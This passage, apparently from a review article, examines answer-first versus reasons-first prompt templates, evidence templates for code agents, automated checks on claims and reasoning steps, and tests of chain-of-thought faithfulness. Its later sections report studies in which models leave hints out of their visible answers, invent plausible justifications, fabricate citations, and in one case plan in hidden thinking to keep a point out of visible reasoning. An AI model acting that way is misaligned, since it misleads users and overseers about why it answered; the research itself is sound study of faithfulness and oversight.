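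The template requires the answer twice, once before the analysis (the preview) and once after it (the conclusion). If the scoring program read the last line, it scored an answer given after the facts and analysis, as in a reasons-first template. Qian and colleagues don't describe how they extracted the answers or report how often the preview and conclusion differed. Their ablations, which removed one part of the template at a time, give some indication of which parts mattered. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

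| Prompt | Financial news | Consumer contracts | Hearsay rule | Medical research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 94.3 | 93.9 | 49.5 | 86.1 | 80.9 |
| Chain of thought | 92.7 | 91.5 | 49.7 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| SEF, complete | 95.5 | 96.1 | 54.5 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| SEF without the instruction to answer first and last | 94.5 | 92.3 | 41.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SEF without a separate conclusion | 70.9 | 68.9 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 61.4 |
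| SEF without any instructions on presentation | 35.1 | 67.5 | 53.8 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

Removing the instruction to state the answer first and last lowered the average by 5.1 points, about as much as removing the request for specific facts (4.5 points) or for technical terms (4.3 points). The ablations therefore provide no evidence that the position of the answer is especially important. Removing the separate conclusion at the end lowered the average by 22.5 points, over four times as much, so if any part of the template drives its accuracy, it is the conclusion.

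But these losses are suspiciously large. Without the instructions on presentation, the models scored 35.1% on the financial questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. The same models scored 94.3% when they gave only a yes or no, so removing some headings is unlikely to have made them choose the wrong answer most of the time. More likely, the program could not find a yes or no in many replies and counted them as errors. That doesn't fully explain the hearsay column, which barely changed. If the program instead assigned a default answer to replies it couldn't read, each score would move towards the share of questions for which the default is right.

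The same problem may affect the main comparison. The SEF prompt specified the exact words of the final answer, while the chain-of-thought prompt only told the model to determine the correct answer at the end. Verma's rescoring of GSM8K answers showed that the extraction rule alone can shift accuracy by far more than 5.3 points. Unreadable answers could also help explain why a bare yes or no beat a chain of thought. One of the four models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained to reason before it responds, so it may have worked out its answer before it wrote the preview.

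Qian and colleagues also report that six measures of an explanation's form correlate with correctness, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.42. They call three of these measures "faithfulness". One counts technical terms and gives full marks for five or more, another counts phrases such as "based on" and "according to", and the third counts signs of specific detail, such as numbers and quotations. None of them tests whether the stated reasons produced the answer. The measure with the strongest correlation, 0.42, is how explicitly the reply states its answer. If the program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong, that measure would correlate with correctness even if explicit answers were no better than the others.

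The experiment shows that a template with an answer at the top can score well when it also ends with one, but not that committing to an answer before reasoning makes a model more accurate.

### Tasks where writing the reasons first does harm

Better evidence for answering first comes from *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026), in which models were given an image and three statements about it, exactly one of them true. The false statements were plausible, such as one that called a quartz kitchen countertop marble. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 9.2% of 500 items wrong when it explained first and 5.0% when it answered first. Answering first corrected 29 errors and introduced 8, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.001).

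The smaller 3-billion-parameter version also improved when it answered first, with its error rate falling from 14.2% to 8.2%. That made it slightly more accurate than the larger model was when it explained first. Two models from another family, InternVL2, also did better when they answered first, though the larger gained only 1.4 points.

Hoque and Hossain suggest that a fluent passage about a plausible but false statement can lead the model to choose it, though they did not test this explanation by editing the text. Writing about the task first can also help, as in the car wash example, if it brings up a fact that the model would otherwise overlook. But when the evidence is in the picture and the model can see it at once, writing first may add only a chance of error.

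Each order also has a practical problem. When the larger InternVL2 model explained first, it stopped before giving an answer on 16 of the 500 items. These items account for only part of the increase in errors, since its error rate without them was still 9.3%, compared with 8.4% when it answered first. When it answered first, the same model often left out the reasons. If the prompt required a checklist of visual evidence after the answer, 90% of its replies contained only the answer line.

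Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in driving and robotics. Reasoning before acting helped their weaker models, but made little difference to stronger ones or made them worse. Models that decided first and explained afterwards did better overall. But the researchers trained the models separately for each order, so the gain may come partly from the training.

Other tests with images found no consistently better order. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of about 7 billion parameters. On images that contradicted a statement, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79% when it explained first and 52% when it answered first. On the same images, LLaVA-1.5 did better when it answered first, scoring 76% compared with 62%. After Qwen2.5-VL was trained on both orders, its gap shrank to 1 point.

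Reversing the order can also have a large effect on a model's answers without making them more accurate. In one of their tests, Qwen2.5-VL had to match a caption to one of two similar pictures. When the first picture was right, it scored 71.5% giving its reasons first and 42.5% giving its answer first. When the second was right, it scored 55.5% and 82.5% respectively. The averages for the two orders are almost the same, 63.5% and 62.5%, so reversing the order mostly changed which picture the model favoured.

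Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. But a model that ignores its explanations would also give the same answer in both orders. When the second picture was right, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time, but it was correct in only 0.8% of those cases because it almost always chose the first picture. And if the reasons do guide the answer, moving them below the answer should sometimes change it.

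### Questions with no right answer

People also use templates for ratings and opinions, where the order can change the result without making it better or worse. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were American residents. The models gave a choice alone, a choice and then a short explanation, or a short explanation and then a choice. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one the model made without explaining.

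| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

An explanation that follows a choice can't affect it, so the changes in the middle column must have other causes, such as random sampling or the different instructions. They give a rough estimate of how much the choices vary without any effect from the explanation. For Phi-4, this variation is so large that explaining first adds only about 9 points, compared with 34 points for Gemma.

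Gemma's ratings of the housing also fell when it explained first, by an average of 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi-4's ratings rose about as often as they fell, so its average hardly moved. All three models mentioned the distance between the housing and the resident's home more often when they explained first, but Cai and colleagues did not test whether these mentions caused the changes in ratings. Since the survey has no correct answers, the experiment can't show which order represents residents better, but it does show that ratings collected in different orders are not comparable.

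### When the order matters

The case for putting the reasons first is strongest when the model has no hidden thinking and the question needs intermediate steps, as in mathematics. It is also reasonable, on thinner evidence, for questions with an unstated condition, like the car wash. In both cases, the written reasons can supply something the model needs before it answers. For judgements about pictures, and other tasks where the model can often recognise the answer at once, putting the reasons first may help, do nothing or do harm. Developers can test this by running a sample of questions in both orders and counting how many each order gets right that the other gets wrong. Comparing only the overall scores could miss changes that cancel out.

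The order of the visible fields should matter less for models that think before they respond, because they can reach an answer before writing any field. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that requiring a format usually reduces accuracy less when thinking is on. But none of the order experiments compared the same model with and without hidden thinking, and most used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

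The model can fill in the reasons before the answer even if the reader wants the answer at the top, because the program can display the answer field above the reasons. The reader has to wait until the model has finished, which may be a problem in a live conversation such as a job interview but is usually harmless in a written report.

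## Templates that demand evidence, and how the entries can be checked

A template field can require specific evidence, such as the remainder when 3,599 is divided by each prime up to its square root. Such a field is much harder to fill correctly without doing the work than a "why" field that accepts any sentence. Templates with such fields suit code well because an entry can cite a file name and line number.

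### Semi-formal reasoning about code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026), two Meta researchers, tested an evidence template on *agents*, language models that can use tools such as a file search. They wanted to know whether an agent can work out what code does by reading it, without running it. In their main task, the agent is given two *patches* (changes to a program's code) meant to fix the same bug and has to say whether the project's tests would give the same results with either patch. Running the tests gives the right answer, so scoring needs no human judgement.

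Their template, which they call semi-formal reasoning, has the agent do four things in order:

1. State as premises what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, trace the code that runs under each patch and predict whether the test passes.
3. Name a test that gives different results, or argue that no such test exists.
4. Derive the conclusion from the definition of equivalent patches and answer yes or no.

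One of their examples comes from Django, a Python web framework. The bug affected years before 1000 when Django printed them with two digits. One patch calls `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the other takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give 76. Without the template, the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent because it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function.

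With the template, the agent searched the file and found that line 340 defines another function called `format`, which expects a date. Python checks the file for a name before checking its built-in functions, so this function shadows the built-in one. The first patch therefore passes it the number 476, and the program crashes when the function tries to read the day from that number. The agent named the test that would fail and correctly answered that the patches were not equivalent. Its answer has a heading for function definitions that isn't in the template Ugare and Chandra print, so they may have used another version for this example.

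### Results and costs

Ugare and Chandra compared the template with a short prompt that didn't prescribe how the agent should reason. They also tried it on two other tasks. In fault localisation, the agent is given a failing test and must find the faulty lines of code. The score is the share of bugs for which its top five guesses cover every faulty region. In code question answering, two other language models grade the agent's answers against experts' marking schemes. A step is one action by the agent, such as opening a file.

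| Task | Model | Short prompt | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 curated patch pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 → 28 |
| 200 agent-written patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 → 38 |
| 200 agent-written patches | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 → 43 |
| 43 bugs to locate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 72.1% | not given |
| 90 bugs to locate | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not given |
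| 90 bugs to locate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not given |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11 → 20 |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 18 → 25 |

The curated pairs were deliberately hard, and many looked alike but behaved differently. The agent-written patches were a random sample, half of them correct, and the agent compared each with a known correct fix. The template helped both models on these patches. Ugare and Chandra describe the template as consistently better on all three tasks, but that holds only for Opus. Sonnet gained almost nothing on the questions and did slightly worse at finding faults. Some of the gains for Opus are also small, since 4.5 points on 90 bugs is four bugs.

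The template roughly doubled or tripled the number of steps, so the gain may come partly from reading more code. The experiment had no condition in which an agent with the short prompt had to read as much. Two other results suggest that the template does more than increase the amount of reading. When Opus judged the 200 patches in a single call, with the changed files in the prompt, it scored 87.5%. When it could explore the whole project with the short prompt, it scored 87.0%, so access to more code didn't help until the template made the agent use it. And when Opus received all the relevant code at once and had to find faults in a single call, the template raised its score from 55.6% to 63.9%, a difference of only about three bugs.

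### Whether an agent can skip cases

Ugare and Chandra's error analysis contradicts their claim that with their template the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". In some of the mistakes Opus still made on the 200 patches, the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. In others, it guessed what a library did from the names of its functions, or noticed a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it.

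The curated pairs show the same weakness. The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. With the short prompt, the agent wrongly saw a difference in 22 of the equivalent pairs and missed the difference in 15 of the non-equivalent ones. The template cut the false alarms to 7 but the misses only to 12, so most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Missing a difference usually means that the agent failed to trace some path through the code, so if the template stopped the agent from skipping cases, the misses should have fallen much further.

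An agent can also follow the template closely and still be wrong. One question was whether a program needed its check for an empty build directory. Opus traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed that code further along already handled that case, but its long list of accurate observations made the conclusion look well supported. The answer scored 57%, and Ugare and Chandra give it as an example of how deeper reasoning can produce more confident mistakes.

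The template is only text in the prompt, so the agent can write "PASS, because the behaviour is unchanged" without opening a file. Constrained decoding wouldn't prevent this, because it can require an entry for every test but can't check whether the agent traced each one. The template does make omissions much easier to spot than they are in free-form prose, because a reader who has the list of tests can see which ones the agent left out. Nobody has measured how often the entries were right, because Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers. They explain that judging each step would need expert review, and they accept that some right answers may rest on flawed reasoning.

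### Evidence that looks right but isn't

References are the clearest case of evidence fields that a model can fill without finding any evidence. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models to support 144 claims with references from memory, under five kinds of instruction. They then searched for each of the 17,443 resulting references in two large databases of academic papers. Even for the best model, they could match at most 47.5% of the references to a real paper. The bibliographic fields were well formed throughout, even under the instructions that lowered the match rate most.

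The databases don't contain everything, so an unmatched reference may still exist. The researchers could not determine whether 36% to 61% of the references were real, but a check of 100 references suggested that many of the undetermined ones were invented. The models had no search tool, and a model that can look up papers should do better. The experiment still shows that a correctly formatted reference is poor evidence that the model consulted anything. Measures of explanation quality that count phrases such as "according to", like those of Qian and colleagues, are also poor evidence of this.

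*GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for drafting legal answers, notes that an answer with a correct conclusion can score well even if its citations are fabricated or loosely matched. Its stricter rule counts an answer as correct only if the conclusion is right and every citation leads to a passage that the search returned.

### From a filled field to a verified one

How much an entry establishes depends on what someone has checked. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, built this idea into software that supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes entries, and ordinary program code, which the agent can't influence by argument, grades each field on a four-step scale:

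- *Open*: the field has no entry.
- *Filled*: the agent has written something, but without a recognisable source.
- *Cited*: the entry names a file and line that exist.
- *Witnessed*: the software has run the code itself and observed the result.

A cited entry may still misdescribe the line it cites, as He and colleagues point out. In the Django example, an agent could cite the exact line of the first patch and still claim that it calls the built-in function. If the agent writes that it reproduced a crash, the field stays at "cited" until the software has reproduced the crash too. The software also rejects some final answers, such as accepting a patch when the record already contains a failing test.

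He and colleagues tested the highest grade on possible bugs in which a program tries to use a missing value. Their agent found inputs that demonstrably triggered 293 of 475 such bugs, compared with 253 for an agent that had the same ability to run code but kept no evidence record. A reproduced crash is strong evidence of a bug because anyone can repeat it, but failing to reproduce one is much weaker evidence that the bug doesn't exist, since the agent may not have found the right input.

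They also compared their system with Ugare and Chandra's template on judging patches, this time without running any code, and their system did better on every measure they report. To find out why, they put the original template into their supervising software. For fault localisation, most of the gain remained, so it came mainly from keeping a lasting record and reminding the agent what was missing. For judging patches, the redesigned template and the rules for releasing an answer mattered more.

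Most claims can't be checked by running code. For those, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a simpler procedure in which each claim must come with its source and the type of evidence. A program tries to fetch the source and rejects the claim if it can't, which catches invented sources. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, the program compares it with the stored value. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it from only the claim and the cited passage, so this part of the check still depends on a model.

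A source that supports a claim may itself be wrong. The auditing instructions in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial agents, therefore require two verdicts on each claim: whether the agent's record supports it, and whether it is true. If an agent accurately reported an outdated share count from a company's website, the claim would be marked as supported but false.

These checks all apply to single claims. But every claim in an argument can be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Researchers have tried three quite different ways of checking the steps between claims.

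### Counting the steps

The easiest check covers only the structure of the reasoning. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a form resembling code. Each step has a name from a short list, such as `evaluate_rule`, along with its inputs and outputs. Nobody can run this code, because the model writes each output, but a program can search it.

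One of their tasks is to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes by applying a list of rules. The model first writes out the rules and then evaluates them. A simple audit compares the number of rules with the number of `evaluate_rule` steps, and a mismatch suggests that the model skipped a rule. The numbers didn't match in 14% of responses, and 21% of those had the right answer, compared with 47% of the responses that passed the audit.

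The audit therefore detects something real, but passing it means little, since more than half of the responses that passed were wrong. From these figures, the share of all wrong answers that the audit flagged is

$$\frac{0.14 \times 0.79}{0.14 \times 0.79 + 0.86 \times 0.53} \approx 0.20$$

or about one in five. The other four in five had the right number of steps and an error somewhere else, such as the wrong measurement from the patient's notes.

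The count also depends on a list the model wrote itself. In the 3,599 example, an audit would catch a model that lists seventeen primes and tests sixteen, but it would miss one that leaves 59 off the list and tests every prime on it, or one that records a false remainder for 59. A program that generates the list independently could catch the missing prime, and a calculator could catch the false remainder.

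Some of the audits checked the arithmetic. On a related task with formulas, 49% of the responses failed an exact check of their calculations, yet their final answers were correct about as often as the rest (84% against 83%). This is probably because the scoring accepted answers within a tolerance, while the audit required exact equality. An audit can therefore flag many flaws that don't affect whether the answer is scored as correct.

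Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that doesn't have to be written by hand. It learns which sequences of steps are common for a task and flags the unusual ones. On the formula task, the third of responses with the most typical sequences were 97% accurate, and the third with the least typical were 72% accurate. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rule-based task, the more typical responses were less accurate (32% against 46%), though the difference could be due to chance. The method measures how usual the reasoning is, so it can't detect a mistake that the model makes regularly.

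### Translating the steps into logic

A stricter check tests whether each step follows from what came before. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate each step of a chain of thought into formal logic. They then used Z3, a program that can determine whether one set of logical statements implies another.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain of thought includes the step that he is at most 18. Z3 can't derive this from his birth year alone, so the system prompts a language model, which supplies the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step then follows. The system finds the benefit rule, which covers children under 21 who live with a parent, in a source document. Every step now follows from an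 explicit premise, so the reasoning passes.

Reasoning can fail because a step contradicts earlier statements, because the system finds no premises to support it, or because the system can't translate it. Suppose the chain of thought had said that Charlie was at most 15. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, so he could be 15 or younger. By their own definitions, the step would be unsupported rather than contradictory. People can easily miss such distinctions in ordinary language, which is a good reason to have a program make them.

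| Task | Right answers overall | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

On the logic puzzles, answers whose reasoning passed the check were right much more often than usual. On the biomedical questions, their accuracy was only about 3 points higher. Outside the puzzles, the check also rejected most of the right answers. In tax law, only about one in six right answers had reasoning that passed.

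A proof in Z3 is reliable only if the translation and the premises are correct, and a language model produces both. If the model translates "under 21" as "21 or under", Z3 will correctly check a proof that uses the wrong rule. A second language model judged 16% of the common-sense premises for the tax questions unacceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that the original reasoning or its premises are correct.

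They also showed the model the errors and let it rewrite its reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the share that passed rose from 45% to 60%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The share of right answers rose by about 1 point on the other two tasks. The feedback mostly taught the model to present its reasoning in a form that passes, so a given pass rate is weaker evidence after rewriting than before.

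### Reviewing one change at a time

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, keep the reasoning in ordinary language but break it into small changes that a language model can judge separately. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of *states*. Each state lists what the solution has established so far, and each change from one state to the next must have a single justification: a cited rule, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. If $\Delta$ is everything that changed between two states, and $L(e)$ is everything that the justification $e$ permits, a step is acceptable only if

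$$\Delta(S_{i-1}, S_i) \subseteq L(e_i)$$

The rule is meant to expose hidden premises, which are unstated assumptions that an argument needs. In the 3,599 example, the earlier state would be "No prime up to 53 divides 3,599" and the next would be "3,599 is prime". The justification would be that a number is prime if no prime up to its square root divides it. This doesn't permit the change, because the earlier state doesn't cover 59. The model has to add "59 does not divide 3,599" as a separate step to repair the argument, and a judge that repeats the division will find that 59 does divide 3,599.

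To test this, Saldivar and Slivinski used 95 machine-written proofs with one planted error each. GPT-5.5 reviewed them in two ways, either step by step with the changes laid out or as a whole in a single call. It caught 94.7% of the errors step by step and 83.2% as a whole. The table shows how many errors of each kind it caught.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught as a whole |
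|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| All errors | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Nine of the eleven additional errors were hidden premises and the other two were invented citations. The researchers had predicted this pattern because they thought a list of changes would make missing assumptions easier to see than a paragraph would, but not wrong numbers. However, the whole-proof review already caught 95% of the arithmetic errors, so there was almost no room to improve on those. The step-by-step review also used many calls instead of one, which may explain some of its advantage. Saldivar and Slivinski don't report how often either method rejected the 15 sound proofs, so part of the gain could come from stricter judging.

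The advantage disappeared with ordinary mistakes. On 185 expert-level questions, the system approved 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. It rejected the other 80, although 58 of them were right. When two models instead gave each answer a single overall score, 97 and 98 of their 105 highest-scoring answers matched. This would be expected if hidden premises are less common in ordinary answers than among the planted errors, where they made up a third. The step-by-step method still leaves a record of which steps a judge accepted, and it tends to fail on different questions than overall scoring does, so it may be most useful alongside an overall score.

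Reviewing the steps cannot catch an error that never appears as a change. If "at most" is recorded as "at least" in the first state, every later step may still be sound. A separate judge checks the first state, but it is also a language model and can misread the problem in the same way. A review of the steps can also miss a word whose meaning shifts slowly over several steps. No one has tested the system against a model trained to get past its judges.

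*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines a standard record for an agent's claims, evidence and verdicts, and would require one before the agent could store a memory or approve a plan. Chang and Chang have planned a benchmark but make no claim yet about how well the format performs.

### A correct entry may not be the reason for the answer

All these checks compare an entry with something outside the model, such as a file, a document or a rule of logic, and not with the computation that produced the answer. An agent might remember the Django bug from its training data, decide at once that the patches differ, and only then look up line 340. A reader could verify every entry in its template, but the agent would have given the same answer without them. Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that their test cases may appear in training data. They argue that this affects both prompts equally, which is reasonable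 for comparing accuracy but doesn't show that the entries led to the answer.

An entry can also be false and still give the real reason for the answer. The agent that called the patches equivalent probably did so because it believed what it wrote, that `format` was the built-in function. That explanation would fail a check against the file, but a developer could use it to see exactly what went wrong.

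The software built by He and colleagues withholds a verdict that the record doesn't support, so the entries help determine which answers the agent can give. But the agent still chooses what to investigate, and can settle on a verdict early and collect only the entries the software needs to release it.

Knowing whether the entries produced the answer would help predict whether the agent would notice a shadowed function in a project it has never seen. One test would be to rename the local `format` function throughout Django and ask again. The two patches would then give the same result for the year 476, so an agent that traces the code should change its answer.

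## How models write reasons for an answer already settled

Nobody can reliably recognise a post hoc justification from its text alone, so researchers have to experiment on the model. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the stated reasons mention it. They remove or corrupt the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They also try to predict the model's answer from its internal computations before it has written any reasoning.

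*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the question through the written reasoning to the answer. If the answer comes directly from the question, the reasoning may look convincing but has no effect. A "why" field below the answer is never on the path from question to answer, but it can still be faithful if it accurately describes the hidden thinking or the computation behind the answer.

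### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint in the prompt that favours a wrong option. In later versions, the hint is often a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Models rarely mentioned it, as Young recounts in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026).

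In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic repeated the test on models with hidden thinking. According to Young, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it had followed 39% of the time. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) say the same study found mentions in less than 20% of samples. The rate varied widely between models and kinds of hint, which may explain the gap between the two figures.

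In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same behaviour without planting anything. They asked models pairs of ordinary questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" As Cox and colleagues describe the result, models leaned systematically towards yes or no and then justified that answer in their chain of thought. A model might answer yes to both questions and give a sensible-sounding comparison each time, without mentioning its leaning towards yes. At least one of those comparisons must be wrong.

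A failed hint test is strong evidence against an explanation, because the explanation left out something that changed the answer. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model mentioned one influence the experimenters already knew about. The test also requires models that follow the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models stop following hints as they improve, which would leave researchers with fewer cases to study.

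### What counts as mentioning the hint

Young shows that measured faithfulness also depends heavily on how one decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young collected 10,276 cases in which twelve open-weight models had switched to the hinted answer, and classified each case in three ways. The first method searched the reasoning for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then asked a panel of three language models about the cases the search missed. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows how often each method counted the reasoning as faithful, for four of the models and for all twelve together.

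| Model | Word search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models for faithfulness when judged by the search and panel, but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The results differed most for cases involving remarks from a professor or other authority, of which the search and panel counted 97% as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 only 54%.

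Much of the disagreement is about which mentions should count as faithful. A model might write "The professor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" and then present a derivation of C. A word search would count this as faithful because it mentions the professor. A stricter judge would not, because according to the text, the remark didn't matter. Readers who want to know what caused an answer need the stricter standard, but applying it takes judgement, and Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and between 75% and 95% in Young's, though the prompts and the version of the model also differed.

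### What the visible answer leaves out

A user who receives a completed template usually sees only the visible answer, which may leave out influences found in the hidden thinking. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the visible answer and the hidden thinking separately for words connected with the hint. The study covers the same twelve models and 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

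| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Hidden thinking omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When a model's hidden thinking mentioned the hint, its visible answer left the hint out 63% of the time. This rate varied widely between models and was 95% for Step-3.5-Flash but 20% for Qwen3.5-27B. It also varied with the kind of hint, from 39% when the hint was attributed to a professor to 63% when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

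These figures are less relevant to a "why" field than they first appear, because most of the visible answers from the models with the highest rates were a single letter. In one of Young's examples, GPT-OSS-120B noted the stolen answer key in its hidden thinking and then replied "B". An answer like that leaves out every reason, including the hint. The method may also exaggerate the gap, because its search terms include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of hidden thinking than in a short answer.

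A required "why" field prevents a model from answering with only a letter, so the more relevant cases are those in which a model gave reasons. One question asked about diabetes and urinary catheters, and the hint favoured option D, that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits form on a catheter. DeepSeek-R1's hidden thinking included the point that high blood sugar promotes the growth of bacteria, which supported option B. Its visible answer was D, with the explanation that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. Young found none of this explanation in the hidden thinking. The explanation sounds like medical knowledge, and a reader could spend time checking it without learning about the hint.

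Young found such invented justifications in a minority of more than 60 cases read by hand, so nobody knows how common they would be if the template required reasons. Some models did better on the same kind of question. When told about the stolen answer key, DeepSeek-R1 once wrote in its visible answer that it had taken its answer from the key. GPT-OSS-120B's hidden thinking, by contrast, sometimes included plans to keep a point out of the visible reasoning, so brevity can't explain every omission. Young suspects that training is the cause, because it often rewards a correct final answer without checking whether the explanation matches the thinking, but did not test this.

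### Removing or replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model probably didn't use the reasoning to reach it. They found that larger models sometimes answered without relying on their chain of thought.

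Cox and colleagues ran two versions of this test on five small open-weight models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, at most 20% of the answers changed.

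They also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. This had a larger effect, and on the anachronism questions every model changed more than half of its answers. The models didn't need any reasoning to answer those questions, but they followed bad reasoning when given it. Replacing the reasoning therefore shows whether a model can be swayed by what it reads, but not whether it relied on its own reasoning to reach its original answer.

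Even the ellipsis result calls for some caution. On the logic questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 65% when it answered directly and 90% with a chain of thought. Removing the reasoning should therefore have changed at least a quarter of its correct answers, but replacing it with an ellipsis changed no more than a fifth. This gap could be due to chance, since each test had only 50 answers, or to the different prompts.

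A model can also make a mistake in its written steps, correct it without writing the correction down, and get the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts this as unfaithful, because following the written steps would lead to a different answer. Tests of whether the written reasoning affects the answer don't work on a "why" field placed below the answer, because that field can be faithful without affecting it.

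### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

A more direct test is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations* for each token. A *probe* is a simple program trained to predict something from those numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations just before each model began its chain of thought and trained probes to predict its eventual answer.

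Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations point in that direction. The researchers measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher score than a random question it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

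| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.910 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logic | 0.748 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On the anachronism questions, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the models had written any reasoning. The models got about a fifth of these questions wrong, so probes that detected only the correct answer could not have scored so high. The probes must have detected the answer the model was going to give, even when it was wrong.

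The results only loosely support Cox and colleagues' conclusion that answers are harder to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning is more useful. Reasoning helped about as much on the sports questions as on the logic questions, yet the probes predicted the sports answers much better. On the logic questions, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, and its answers were also the easiest to predict.

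### Steering a model towards the wrong answer

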